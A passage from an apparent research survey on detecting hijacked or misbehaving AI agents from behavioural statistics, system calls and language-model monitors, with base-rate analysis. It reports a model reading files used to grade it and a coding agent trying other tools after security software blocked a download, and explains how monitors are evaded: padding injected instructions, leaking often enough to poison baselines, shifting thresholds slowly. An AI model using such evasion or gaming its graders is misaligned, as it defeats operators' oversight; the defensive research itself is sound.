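| Language model judging actions | 0.856 | 0.930 |

These results for behaviour are much better than 0.640. The improvement from the second row to the third also suggests that the order of actions helps, although the third detector is a more flexible model, which alone might explain the improvement.

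Both benchmarks contain shortcuts. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases occurs in 99.6% of the sessions with successful attacks and in none of the harmless ones, so searching for these phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998. A real attacker could word the instructions differently.

The behavioural detectors also relied on a shortcut: their most important feature on AgentDrift was the average length of tool responses. These were shorter in attacked sessions, even at steps where nothing harmful happened, probably because of how a language model wrote the sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the detection rate fell from 77% to 3% for the detector with tool counts and from 68% to zero for the sequence detector.

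None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 whether they used text or behaviour. Only the language model, which had not learned AgentDrift's quirks, worked on both benchmarks. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on an operator's own agents.

An average can also hide poor results on attacks that barely show in an agent's behaviour. *AgentDrift* tests six simple surface features, which flagged 88% of full hijacks, 23% of delayed ones and 8% of partial ones. They also flagged 10.5% of harmless sessions, a slightly higher rate than for partial hijacks.

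### System calls that expose hidden theft

The best evidence that behaviour can reveal what an agent's transcript misses comes from system calls. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of a Claude agent in isolated containers. They kept each session's system calls and the application's own record (the tool descriptions, prompt and transcript). The attacks included malicious user requests, planted instructions and tampered tools.

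They summarised the system calls in 57 numbers, such as the count and rate of each call and how many different files and addresses the programs used. They then trained a tree ensemble with one family of attacks left out at a time and tested it on that family. Its average AUROC was 0.750. Adding 29 counts and other structural features of the application's record raised this to 0.850, and the detector still did not interpret any text. Falco, a widely used set of signature rules for servers, scored 0.572.

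Giving the monitor text to read also helped here. King and colleagues trained a small language model on a written summary of the same system calls, and it scored 0.922.

Each record was much more useful against some attacks than others. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the twelve attack types, this time with the same types in the training data.

| Attack | Application record | System calls | Both |
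| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials secretly copied to a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Poisoned audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Resource exhaustion | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Misleading reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulated preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The transcript of the first attack doesn't show the credentials being read or copied, so checking its content reveals almost nothing. A misleading reference, by contrast, changes what the agent reads and writes but requires no unusual system calls.

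These averages don't measure behavioural statistics alone, because six of the ten detectors were language models that read the records as text. The labels also made the task easier, because King and colleagues counted an attack as harmful only if a rule recognised its effects in the recorded evidence. An attack that left no trace therefore could not count as a miss.

Models that processed the system calls in order did worse than models that used counts, which fits the earlier finding that order matters less for flexible agents than for sendmail. The tree ensemble also worked fairly well on a different agent, with an AUROC of 0.842 using both records. Another detector's AUROC dropped to 0.662 because it relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude's software creates in every session, while more than half of the other agent's sessions had none.

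### Simulated fraud patterns and a small trace test

In *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that behavioural features scored higher than a text classifier limited to the current turn, but lower than one that could use the last three turns. They generated 12,000 interactions from templates and trained a tree ensemble on 42 features modelled on fraud detection. A group of 11 features that track the whole session, such as bursts of risky actions and first-time email recipients, had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for features of the prompt. The text classifier, which used a language model's representation of the conversation, had an AUROC of 0.85 with the current turn and 0.94 with the last three.

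However, the 11 features closely match the simulated attacks. One feature counts the turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something outside, and three of the four types of simulated attack include both steps. This feature also requires someone to decide which files are sensitive, which is partly a judgement about content. The experiment mainly shows that a detector can recognise an attack pattern when its designer knows the pattern in advance.

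Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model on about 81,000 examples, including 35,026 synthetic logs of agents at work. The model then classified 30 new logs, which listed times, agents, tools and parameters.

| | Malicious | Suspicious | Benign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 malicious workflows | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 benign workflows | 10 | 5 | 0 |

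The model gave the label "malicious" to a larger share of the benign workflows than of the malicious ones. If "suspicious" also counts as an alarm, it flagged all 30. For example, it classified as data theft a workflow that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report.

Del Rosario attributes this to the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. Telling the model that most workflows are harmless, and showing it an example of each kind, did not change the results. Thirty logs are too few for precise error rates. The model could also read tool names and parameters, so this is not a test of behavioural statistics alone. But it shows that harmless work often has the same outline as an attack, and that a detector needs many examples of harmless work to learn the difference.

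### Detecting failure is different from detecting harm

Some of the highest reported accuracies are for detecting agents that fail at their tasks. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, treats execution failures and safety risks as separate targets. The distinction matters because a failing agent may repeat itself, hit errors or give up, while an agent that steals data successfully may do none of these.

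Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, used 16 features of recorded sessions, including token counts, delays, numbers of steps and similarity between prompts. A tree ensemble using these features correctly classified 98% of sessions with a stock-market assistant and 95% with a research assistant.

These figures are less impressive than they look because of how Pathak and colleagues defined an anomaly. They labelled a session anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the expected path, or used any agent or tool more than once, so querying a database twice was enough. About half of the anomalous stock-market sessions had such repeats. A detector given the total number of steps and the number of different steps can calculate whether any were repeated, so it is partly recomputing the label.

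*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) used a better standard for failure, based on whether a customer-service agent left the database in the correct state. Across 660 runs, the number of steps predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.716, and transcript length with an AUROC of 0.640. Failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones for an airline agent (0.740), but were slightly more likely to be shorter for a retail agent (0.456). A rule that flags long sessions would therefore help with the airline agent but do slightly worse than guessing with the retail agent.

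In this test, counting steps identified failed runs better than a language model that read the transcripts. The model scored 0.433 and called 99% of the runs failures. Both successful and failed runs can end with a polite message handing the customer over to a human, so the text gave the model little evidence of the outcome. Simple counts can therefore work better than content checks, but this result applies to failed tasks, and most of the failed agents had just stopped too early.

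### Monitors that judge what the agent does

How a monitor uses text can matter as much as whether it has access to text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested language models as monitors on about 6,200 transcripts. The attacks in these transcripts were either prompt injections or decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocuous requests.

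Two of the monitors received the same conversation. The content-framed monitor scored every message and judged the intent behind the tasks as a whole, while the action-framed monitor scored only the agent's messages and judged what the agent was doing. A third monitor received only the agent's current message.

| Monitor | Split-up tasks, AUROC | Injected instructions, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
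| Content-framed, whole conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Action-framed, whole conversation | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Action-framed, current message only | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The content-framed monitor failed on injections because the harmless sessions contained the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones, and differed only in that the agent refused to follow them. A monitor that reacts to malicious text will flag both kinds of session. This one flagged at least 63% of the harmless sessions at every threshold.

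Both kinds of monitor read text. The action-framed monitor had access to an email's contents and recipients and could compare them with the user's request. A behavioural statistic, such as the number of emails sent, contains none of that information. The experiment supports looking for evidence in an agent's actions, but it doesn't show that a detector can evaluate those actions without reading them.

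Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the action-framed monitor's first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. It did in 95% of injection attacks but only 43% of decomposition attacks, and the mistimed alarms were mostly too early. With most of the models tested, action-framed monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the sessions in which agents refused a split-up task at the first harmful step. A single language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the new tool responses, so results on real sessions could differ.

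### What has been tested

In most of these experiments, the monitor judged one session at a time, and few experiments used clock times. Yu and colleagues had no clock times, so they measured bursts by number of turns. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates the average, spread and shape of the distribution of time gaps between an agent's recent calls. The monitor combines these with tool frequencies, the variety of arguments and its own earlier verdicts, so it can raise an alarm even when the timing is normal.

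*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found differences in request timing between six web agents, with Claude working fast and consistently and Gemini slowly but at even intervals. These differences might help a service notice that somebody is using a stolen account with a different agent, but they don't show that an agent's timing changes when it does something harmful.

The available methods for detecting harm spread over several sessions mostly rely on content. Brown and colleagues group requests by meaning, as described in the previous section. *Magnet* (2026) instead keeps a checklist of dangerous capabilities for each user and ticks off those that the user's sessions demonstrate. Ticks are permanent, so harmless sessions can't dilute the evidence. Deciding whether a session demonstrates a capability still requires reading the session.

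In the table, "tested" means that an experiment on agents reported an AUROC or error rate for a detector that used the statistic, alone or with other statistics, and did not interpret text. The detector may still have worked poorly, or its precision may be too low for a real service (see "False alarms when misbehaviour is rare"). A dash means there is no particular reason to expect a change.

| Misbehaviour | Counts and sizes | Rates and timing | Order of actions | Failed or refused calls | Links between accounts or agents |
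| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious user, one session | tested | tested for system calls only | tested for system calls only | untested | – |
| Malicious user, many sessions or accounts | – | untested | – | untested | untested |
| Agent hijacked by planted instructions | tested | tested for system calls only | tested | untested | untested |
| Tampered tool | tested | tested for system calls only | tested for system calls only | untested | untested |
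| Agent using unauthorised means for its assigned goal | untested | – | untested | untested | untested |

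## Learning what normal behaviour looks like

The experiments in the previous section had labelled sessions for the detectors to learn from. An operator usually has only unlabelled records of its own agents, which may go back only a few days. To build a baseline from them, the operator has to decide which sessions to compare with one another, how far back to look, which sessions to leave out and how often to recalculate the baseline.

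### New agents and mixed tasks

A new agent has too little history for a detector to learn its normal behaviour and keep false alarms rare. Suppose a detector flags any session that uploads more data than all *n* earlier ones. If the sessions are all harmless and of the same kind, each of the *n* + 1 is equally likely to be the largest, so the newest one causes a false alarm with probability 1/(*n* + 1). After 20 sessions, that probability is 4.8%. Reducing it to 0.1% takes 999 sessions, or about 100 days at ten sessions a day, and the operator may well have changed the model by then.

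The usual remedy is to borrow from similar agents, as Cahill and colleagues did for new phone customers. A simple version is a weighted average:

baseline = (*n* × own mean + *k* × group mean) / (*n* + *k*)

If *k* = 20 and the group averages 2 MB, an agent that has averaged 8 MB over five sessions gets a baseline of 3.2 MB. After 100 sessions at the same average, its baseline is 7 MB. The more alike the agents in a group are, the larger *k* should be. Borrowing from the group also gives some protection against an account that is harmful from its first day, because the account's own record counts for little at first.

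An agent with a long history may still have a useless baseline if it does several kinds of work. Suppose 90% of an agent's sessions are summaries that send out 1 MB on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 MB, and 10% are backups that send out 100 MB on average, with a standard deviation of 10 MB. Across all sessions, the mean is 10.9 MB and the standard deviation is 29.9 MB. A summary session that leaks data and sends out 61 MB is then only 1.7 standard deviations above the overall mean, although it is 120 standard deviations above the mean for summaries.

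Separate baselines for summaries and backups would solve this, but each would have less history behind it. The detector would also need a way to identify each session's task. If it infers the task from the agent's behaviour, it may well classify the leaking summary as a backup, because the session most resembles one. A label fixed before the agent starts, such as the name of the workflow that launched it, is safer. A general assistant has no such label unless somebody reads the user's request. Task differences can also inflate a detector's test scores, as in Zavrak's random split, where it could score well by memorising tasks.

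### Harmful sessions in the baseline

If an agent was already leaking data when its operator started recording, the leaks look normal. Account A-207's earlier sessions had a mean upload of 2 MB and a standard deviation of 3 MB, so its 61 MB upload was almost 20 standard deviations above the mean. If the baseline had instead consisted of 100 sessions like those and ten earlier uploads of 61 MB, the mean would have been 7.4 MB and the standard deviation 17.2 MB. Another 61 MB upload would then be only 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and would not be flagged with a limit of *d* = 4.

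Larger leaks would be no easier to detect. If a share *p* of the sessions in the baseline are harmful, and each exceeds the harmless average by Δ, they raise the mean by *p*Δ and the standard deviation to at least Δ√(*p*(1 − *p*)). A harmful session is then at most

(1 − *p*)Δ / (Δ√(*p*(1 − *p*))) = √((1 − *p*)/*p*)

standard deviations above the mean. This equals 4 when *p* is 1/17, or about 6%. A limit of *d* = 4 therefore cannot flag an agent that leaks the same amount in more than one session in 17, however much it leaks.

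Detectors can largely avoid this problem by using the median instead of the mean, and the median distance from the median instead of the standard deviation. Ten leaks in 110 sessions barely change either value. The window method for sequences lacks this protection because a single harmful session adds all its windows to the baseline.

Habits of the model itself are harder to remove. One model in Bühler and colleagues' tests sometimes read the files used to grade it. If every copy of a model sometimes takes the same shortcut, that shortcut is normal for both the agent and its peers. No choice of average will make it look unusual, so somebody has to decide that it is unacceptable and write a rule against it.

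### How much history to keep

Normal behaviour changes, so a detector usually calculates its baseline from a moving window of recent days. A long window gives a steadier estimate but takes longer to adapt. Suppose an agent makes about 200 calls a day until a model update raises this to 400, and the detector raises an alarm when a day's count exceeds 1.5 times the median of the previous days in the window. Ignoring daily variation, it will raise an alarm every day until about half the window falls after the update.

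| Window | Typical error in the median | Days of alarms after the update | Count relative to median if work grows 1% a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 9% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 31 days | 4.5% | 16 | 1.17 |
| 91 days | 2.6% | 46 | 1.58 |

The alarms continue until more than half the days in the window come from after the update. A 91-day window therefore produces a month and a half of false alarms from every agent that received the update. The seven-day window adapts in four days, but it would adapt just as fast if the extra 200 calls came from a thief with a stolen key. The alarms would then stop after the fourth, even if the thief kept making the calls.

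When the work grows gradually (last column), only the 91-day window ever raises an alarm, on about the 41st day. That alarm is useful if an offender is deliberately shifting the baseline (see "Offenders who adapt to the thresholds"), but it is a false alarm if a business is simply giving its agent more to do.

A model update is easier to handle than most changes because the operator usually knows its date. The operator can run the old and new versions on the same tasks beforehand, and double the limits if the new version makes twice as many calls. Peer-relative limits also work through an update. Neither method helps when customers change what they ask for. The window of past behaviour used for comparison must also be long enough to cover regular cycles in the work. If it covers only a week, a month-end report will look unusual every time.

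### Why anomaly detection was studied more than used

Intrusion detection researchers had worked on such problems for more than two decades when Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson published *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Sommer and Paxson asked why so few network administrators used anomaly detection based on machine learning when so many researchers had studied it. They argued that intrusion detection is harder than the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded.

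Unusual activity is often harmless. A program that recognises handwritten letters learns from examples of every letter, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal activity, so an administrator has to work out what anything else means. This problem is at least as serious with agents, because people constantly give them new tasks. One improvement since 2010 is that a language model can now read a flagged session and compare it with the user's request, but the difficulty remains where the text is missing or misleading.

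Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation or spam filtering. An online shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, and a spam filter can let some spam through to avoid losing real mail. But a false alarm from an intrusion detector takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. With agents, the harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the operator does next. Having a language model take a second look costs little, but automatically stopping an agent halfway through a database migration could do more harm than many real attacks. Misses may do more damage than they did in 2010, since an agent can export a customer database in under two minutes.

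Sommer and Paxson's third point was that network traffic varies enormously, even in basic quantities such as bandwidth and the length of connections. Averaging over hours or days makes these measurements steadier but also hides short attacks. Agents that accept any request probably vary just as much. Unlike network administrators, though, their operators can run an agent on the same task fifty times and measure how much its harmless behaviour varies. These repeats only cover tasks the operator has thought of, so they help most with agents that have a fixed job.

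Finally, researchers had poor test data. Network records contain private information, so few organisations publish them, and the best-known public data sets were simulated and about ten years old. Agent records are just as private, and public data sets for agents still consist mainly of artificial sessions. Operators could publish times, sizes and coded tool names without the text, which would be enough to test most behavioural statistics.

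Sommer and Paxson recommended using machine learning in narrow detectors, each aimed at a particular kind of attack, and said designers should be able to explain why each one works. A limit on how much data a customer-support agent sends to outside hosts would fit this advice better than a general score for how unusual the agent's behaviour is.

### Coding agents that look like intruders

Harmless agents can easily look like attackers to security software. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes alarms that coding agents set off on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Sophos, which sells the software, wrote the rules that trigger these alarms to catch human intruders and malware. Measured by the number of machines affected, 56.2% of the alarms that led the software to block something concerned access to passwords and other credentials, and 28.8% concerned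 suspicious ways of running programs.

The most commonly triggered credential rule blocks programs that decrypt the passwords and cookies stored in a browser. GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, triggered it by decrypting this data so that an agent could control a browser. In another case, an agent shut down browser processes, ran a script that read stored browser data, and listed the contents of the Windows credential store. Sophos says these actions would be enough to get a human analyst involved.

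In a third example, OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, tried to download a Python installer from the official site with a Windows tool that intruders often misuse for downloads. The software blocked it. The agent tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to a second tool that intruders also misuse, and the software blocked that too. Switching methods after a failure used to be good evidence of a human attacker, because simple malicious scripts don't do it, but useful coding agents also do it when a command fails. This makes the failure counts and repeated attempts that looked promising in "Detecting unusual rates and volumes" weaker evidence of misbehaviour.

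These percentages are shares of the alarms that agents caused. They don't measure how often an agent's work causes an alarm, and Sophos gives no overall false-positive rate. Sophos is also a vendor describing its own data, and it judged from context that most of the activity was harmless. In one case, Sophos could not confirm why the coding agent Cursor tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder.

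The alarms came from signature rules, but a learned baseline would have a different problem with the same behaviour. If enough developers install GStack, decrypting browser passwords becomes normal for a coding agent, and a hijacked agent could then do it without raising an alarm. Sophos suggests adjusting some rules for known agents and keeping others, because certain actions are risky whoever performs them. That seems right, and it means an operator can't rely on statistics alone to define acceptable behaviour.

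### The DARPA evaluations

Much of the early evidence for anomaly detection came from simulated data. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, using traffic from an imaginary air force base. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, called this the only large-scale attempt he knew of to compare detectors objectively, but criticised nearly every part of it.

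His most important objection was that nobody had checked whether the simulated harmless traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless oddities, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software. The published descriptions gave no sign that the simulation included them.

The traffic was also suspiciously light. On the four days McHugh sampled, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits a second, for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits a second. The evaluators reported false alarms per day, which rise with traffic even if the detector stays the same. If the mix of traffic were similar, a detector with ten false alarms a day in the test would have had about 100 or more in that building.

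The attacks were unrealistic too. Lincoln Laboratory inserted about 300 over ten weeks, including 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights. Only 64 were probes for weaknesses, although probes were by far the most common attack in practice. A detection rate averaged over this mixture is therefore a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Nearly all the attacks that needed a response from a machine targeted a handful of computers, so a developer could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the others. The training data also contained attacks, and although these were identified in lists, their presence made the data a questionable source for learning normal behaviour.

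McHugh argued that the evaluators had to show that none of this had changed the results, though he did not show that it had. In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan reported stronger evidence. One field in the packet headers took certain values only in attack traffic. The simulation had produced this difference by accident, so a detector could use it to catch attacks without learning anything about them. A detector could use the five fixed phrases in AgentDojo's attacks in the same way.

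McHugh also argued that an evaluation should count whatever unit the detector bases its decision on, which might be a packet for one detector and a whole connection for another. The choice of unit affects error rates in agent monitoring too.

### Common errors in security research

Similar mistakes continued long after the DARPA evaluations. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten common errors in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, and found at least three in every paper. The most common was sampling bias, meaning data that don't represent the real problem, which affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, meaning the use of information that would be unavailable in practice, affected 73%. More than half relied solely on laboratory tests, used unsuitable performance measures, or failed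 to consider attacks on the detector.

The reviewers chose the papers as representative examples, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the whole field. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the papers' authors. The 49 who replied mostly agreed with the findings, and all of them accepted that their paper might contain at least one of the errors.

An experiment on Android malware shows how much sampling bias can matter. Researchers often take harmless apps from Google's store and harmful ones from elsewhere. Arp and colleagues trained two detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 harmful ones from either Chinese app stores or Google's.

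| Source of harmful apps | First detector: accuracy | First detector: detection rate | Second detector: accuracy | Second detector: detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese stores | 99.4% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 88.3% |
| Google's store | 98.0% | 84.6% | 94.8% | 73.4% |

The address of Google's store was among the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app, so the first detector had partly learned where apps came from. Without this clue, its accuracy hardly fell because most of the apps were harmless, but it missed more than four times as many harmful ones. RAS-Eval may contain a similar clue, since a single language model produced all its attacked sessions.

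Data snooping is especially easy when building a baseline. A researcher who calculates the mean and standard deviation from all sessions, then tests on some of them, has used the test data to define normal behaviour. Random splits are as misleading here as they were for DeepLog, because they put sessions from both before and after a model update into the baseline, so the test misses false alarms the update could cause. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) makes the same objection to tests on two widely used network data sets. A sound test would build the baseline from the first weeks of an agent's record and measure false alarms in the following weeks.

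Arp and colleagues also recommend comparing complex detectors with simple ones. They re-examined a detector that used an ensemble of neural networks to find an attack on internet-connected devices, and found that a simple limit on packet counts did better. Agent researchers should routinely make this comparison, because counting calls or megabytes takes almost no computation.

The gap between research and practice that Sommer and Paxson described still exists. *SoK: Reshaping Research on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, 2026) argues that the findings of hundreds of papers have had little effect on real operations. Some researchers never test a detector in a network, even an artificial one. Many score individual classifications, while the people who use these systems look at summary reports. If the software combines an agent's flagged actions into one report, 300 flagged actions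 in a session may take no longer to review than one. Apruzzese also points out that nobody can expect a detector to work well once an attacker has compromised it. The same problem arises with any agent that can edit its own log.

Apruzzese's review is mainly an argument, but other recent work supports it. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) reports that rule-based systems still dominate in practice on individual computers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) covers 87 studies on screening security alerts. Only nine used real alerts from a security team or evidence from actual use, while 65 relied on public benchmarks. In *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026), a learned detector did well on a benchmark but raised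 almost no alarms in the researchers' own laboratory network, where signature rules made most of the detections. The test was small, but the learned detector failed even though no attacker was trying to evade it.

### What card issuers have that agent operators lack

Card issuers have long used learned detectors on a large scale, partly because customers report the detectors' mistakes. When a cardholder disputes an unfamiliar charge, the issuer gets a labelled example of fraud, whereas few intrusion detectors have a comparable source of labels.

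*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, 2018) examined two problems with the labels, using more than 75 million real transactions from a three-year period, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. Some labels arrive late, because a customer may not notice a charge for weeks. The labels that arrive quickly are biased, because they come from investigators checking the cards that the detector has just flagged. The detector's own alerts therefore determine which training examples it gets quickly, and a new kind of fraud that it scores as safe gets no prompt label.

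In the experiments, investigators could check about 100 cards a day, while the company processed more than 160,000 transactions, of which at least 300 were fraudulent. Well under 1% of transactions got a prompt label, and the researchers assumed that labels for the rest arrived a week later. Training one model on the investigators' findings and another on the delayed labels, then averaging their scores, worked better than training a single model on everything. In the single model, the many older, mostly ordinary transactions outweighed the few recent and informative ones.

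Thieves also adopt new methods, and customers change their habits. In an earlier comparison, *Learned lessons in credit card fraud detection from a practitioner perspective* (2014), Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that a model trained once and never updated did worst. Frequent updating helps only if new labels keep arriving, so delays in labelling matter.

Agent operators could collect some labels in the same way. A user will probably complain if a hijacked agent sends an embarrassing email or deletes a folder. But an agent could copy a database without anyone noticing, and a malicious user has no reason to report a successful attack. Victims outside the service could often supply the most useful labels, but they may not know that an agent was involved.

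An operator could instead use a content check to label sessions and train a behavioural detector on those labels. The detector would then learn mostly to reproduce the content check's labels, including its misses, which are the cases that behavioural statistics are meant to catch. It might still catch a few of them, for example if an agent moves data in the same way whether or not its text reveals the misbehaviour. To test this, the operator would need labels from another source, such as system calls, reports from victims, or thorough human review of randomly chosen sessions. Random review avoids the bias in the investigators' labels, but if one session in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers will read about 10,000 sessions for each example they find.

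## False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

A detector that seldom makes mistakes can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm if harmful sessions are so rare that the harmless sessions it flags by mistake far outnumber them. To predict precision (the share of alarms that are correct) in a real service, an operator needs both the detector's error rates and the base rate (the share of sessions that are harmful).

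### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* cases, *bN* are harmful and the detector flags *dbN* of them. It also flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* harmless cases. Precision is therefore:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Bayes' theorem turns the probability of an alarm given harm into the probability of harm given an alarm. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the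 base-rate fallacy.

The theorem is easier to use in the form of odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

odds after an alarm = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *d*/*f*

The first factor is the odds before the alarm, which depend on the service. The second is the likelihood ratio, which depends on the detector. In the medical example, multiplying odds of 1 to 9,999 by a likelihood ratio of 99 gives odds of 1 to 101.

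The port-scan test of Jung and colleagues shows how much the base rate matters. Their detector had a likelihood ratio of about 82, and its precision was 96% because more than a fifth of the visitors were scanners. If only one visitor in 100,000 had been a scanner, the same detector's precision would have been 0.08%.

### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson applied this to an imaginary site with a few dozen workstations that together produce a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. If every ten records are treated as one event, there are 100,000 events a day, two of them harmful.

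| Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions lowers precision by only nine percentage points, while a hundredfold increase in the false-positive rate makes the alarms nearly useless. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits an intrusion detector's performance.

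He assumed that a security officer would tolerate false alarms only if they were no more than about half of all alarms. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false.

Axelsson then compared published results with his requirement. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. The best signature-based detector in the DARPA evaluation came close to the requirement, as did two of the models Warrender and colleagues tested. These closer results deserve little weight because the DARPA traffic had weaknesses and Warrender and colleagues measured false positives in a different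 unit.

Axelsson acknowledges that the figure of two intrusions a day is also a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. If there were ten times as many intrusions, a detector that caught all of them with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have a precision of only 17%.

When harm is rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whether or not the detector works. At Axelsson's site, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of events correctly.

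### A million agent sessions a day

Suppose an AI service handles a million agent sessions a day and ten of them are harmful. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate raises nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so one alarm in 1,112 is real. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, the service needs about 104 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
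| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.0009% (9 in a million) | 9 | 50% |

The false-positive rate has to fall by a factor of about 1,100 for half the alarms to be real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one true alarm a day.

The table optimistically keeps the detection rate at 90%. An operator usually lowers the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, which also makes the detector miss more harmful sessions. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful sessions both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that one threshold gives 90% detection at 1% false positives. The AUROC is then 0.995, which would be an excellent result in any of the experiments on agents. But at the threshold where half the alarms are real, this detector catches only 14% of harmful sessions, or one or two of the ten on a typical day.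 Harmless sessions probably produce more extreme scores than a normal distribution predicts, which would lower the detection rate further.

Tests on agents have mostly been too small to show whether a detector is good enough. To establish with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 9 in a million, a researcher needs about 333,000 harmless sessions without a single false alarm. The AgentDrift benchmark has 12,536 sessions, including the harmful ones. An operator can measure the false-positive rate, though not the detection rate, on its own traffic without any labels. Nearly all of its sessions are harmless, so the share that a detector flags is almost exactly the false-positive rate.

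### Calls, sessions and account-months

The base rate depends on whether the detector classifies tool calls, sessions or accounts. Suppose each of the million sessions contains 200 tool calls, and each harmful session contains two harmful calls. Suppose also that the service has a million accounts, each running one session a day, and that the 300 harmful sessions in a 30-day month each come from a different account.

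| Unit | Base rate | Precision at 90% detection, 1% false positives | False-positive rate at which half the alarms are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call | 1 in 10 million | 0.0009% | 9 in 100 million |
| Session | 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 9 in a million |
| Account-month | 3 in 10,000 | 2.6% | 270 in a million |

Judging accounts by the month has much less than the 30-fold advantage it appears to have over judging sessions, because a 1% false-positive rate is much harder to achieve for a month of activity than for one session. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions independently, it will flag 26% of harmless accounts with 30 sessions a month at least once that month. A false-positive rate is of little use to an operator unless researchers report whether it applies to sessions or to months of account activity. The number of false alarms a day is usually a better basis for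 comparison.

Judging an account over a longer period, such as a month, helps when the harm is spread across sessions. If a malicious user runs ten harmful sessions in a month and a detector has a 20% chance of catching each, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one. Adding up evidence over the month could do better still. But an account total dilutes the evidence of a single theft among 29 ordinary sessions, and an alarm at the end of the month comes long after the data was stolen.

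These calculations assume that sessions are independent, which they are not. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, found that agents departed from what their developers wanted in 51.9% of sessions that followed such a departure in the same code repository, compared with 33.6% of other sessions. Many of these departures were ordinary faults rather than harm, but if false alarms cluster in the same way, they will come from fewer accounts than the 26% calculated above, and each of those accounts will cause more of them.

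Axelsson also considered the choice of unit unsettled, and thought that different detectors and intrusions probably need different units. A poorly chosen unit can be misleading. His example has two intrusions every day, so if the unit were a day, the base rate would be 100%, and a useless detector that raised one alarm each morning would have perfect precision.

### Requiring two detectors to agree

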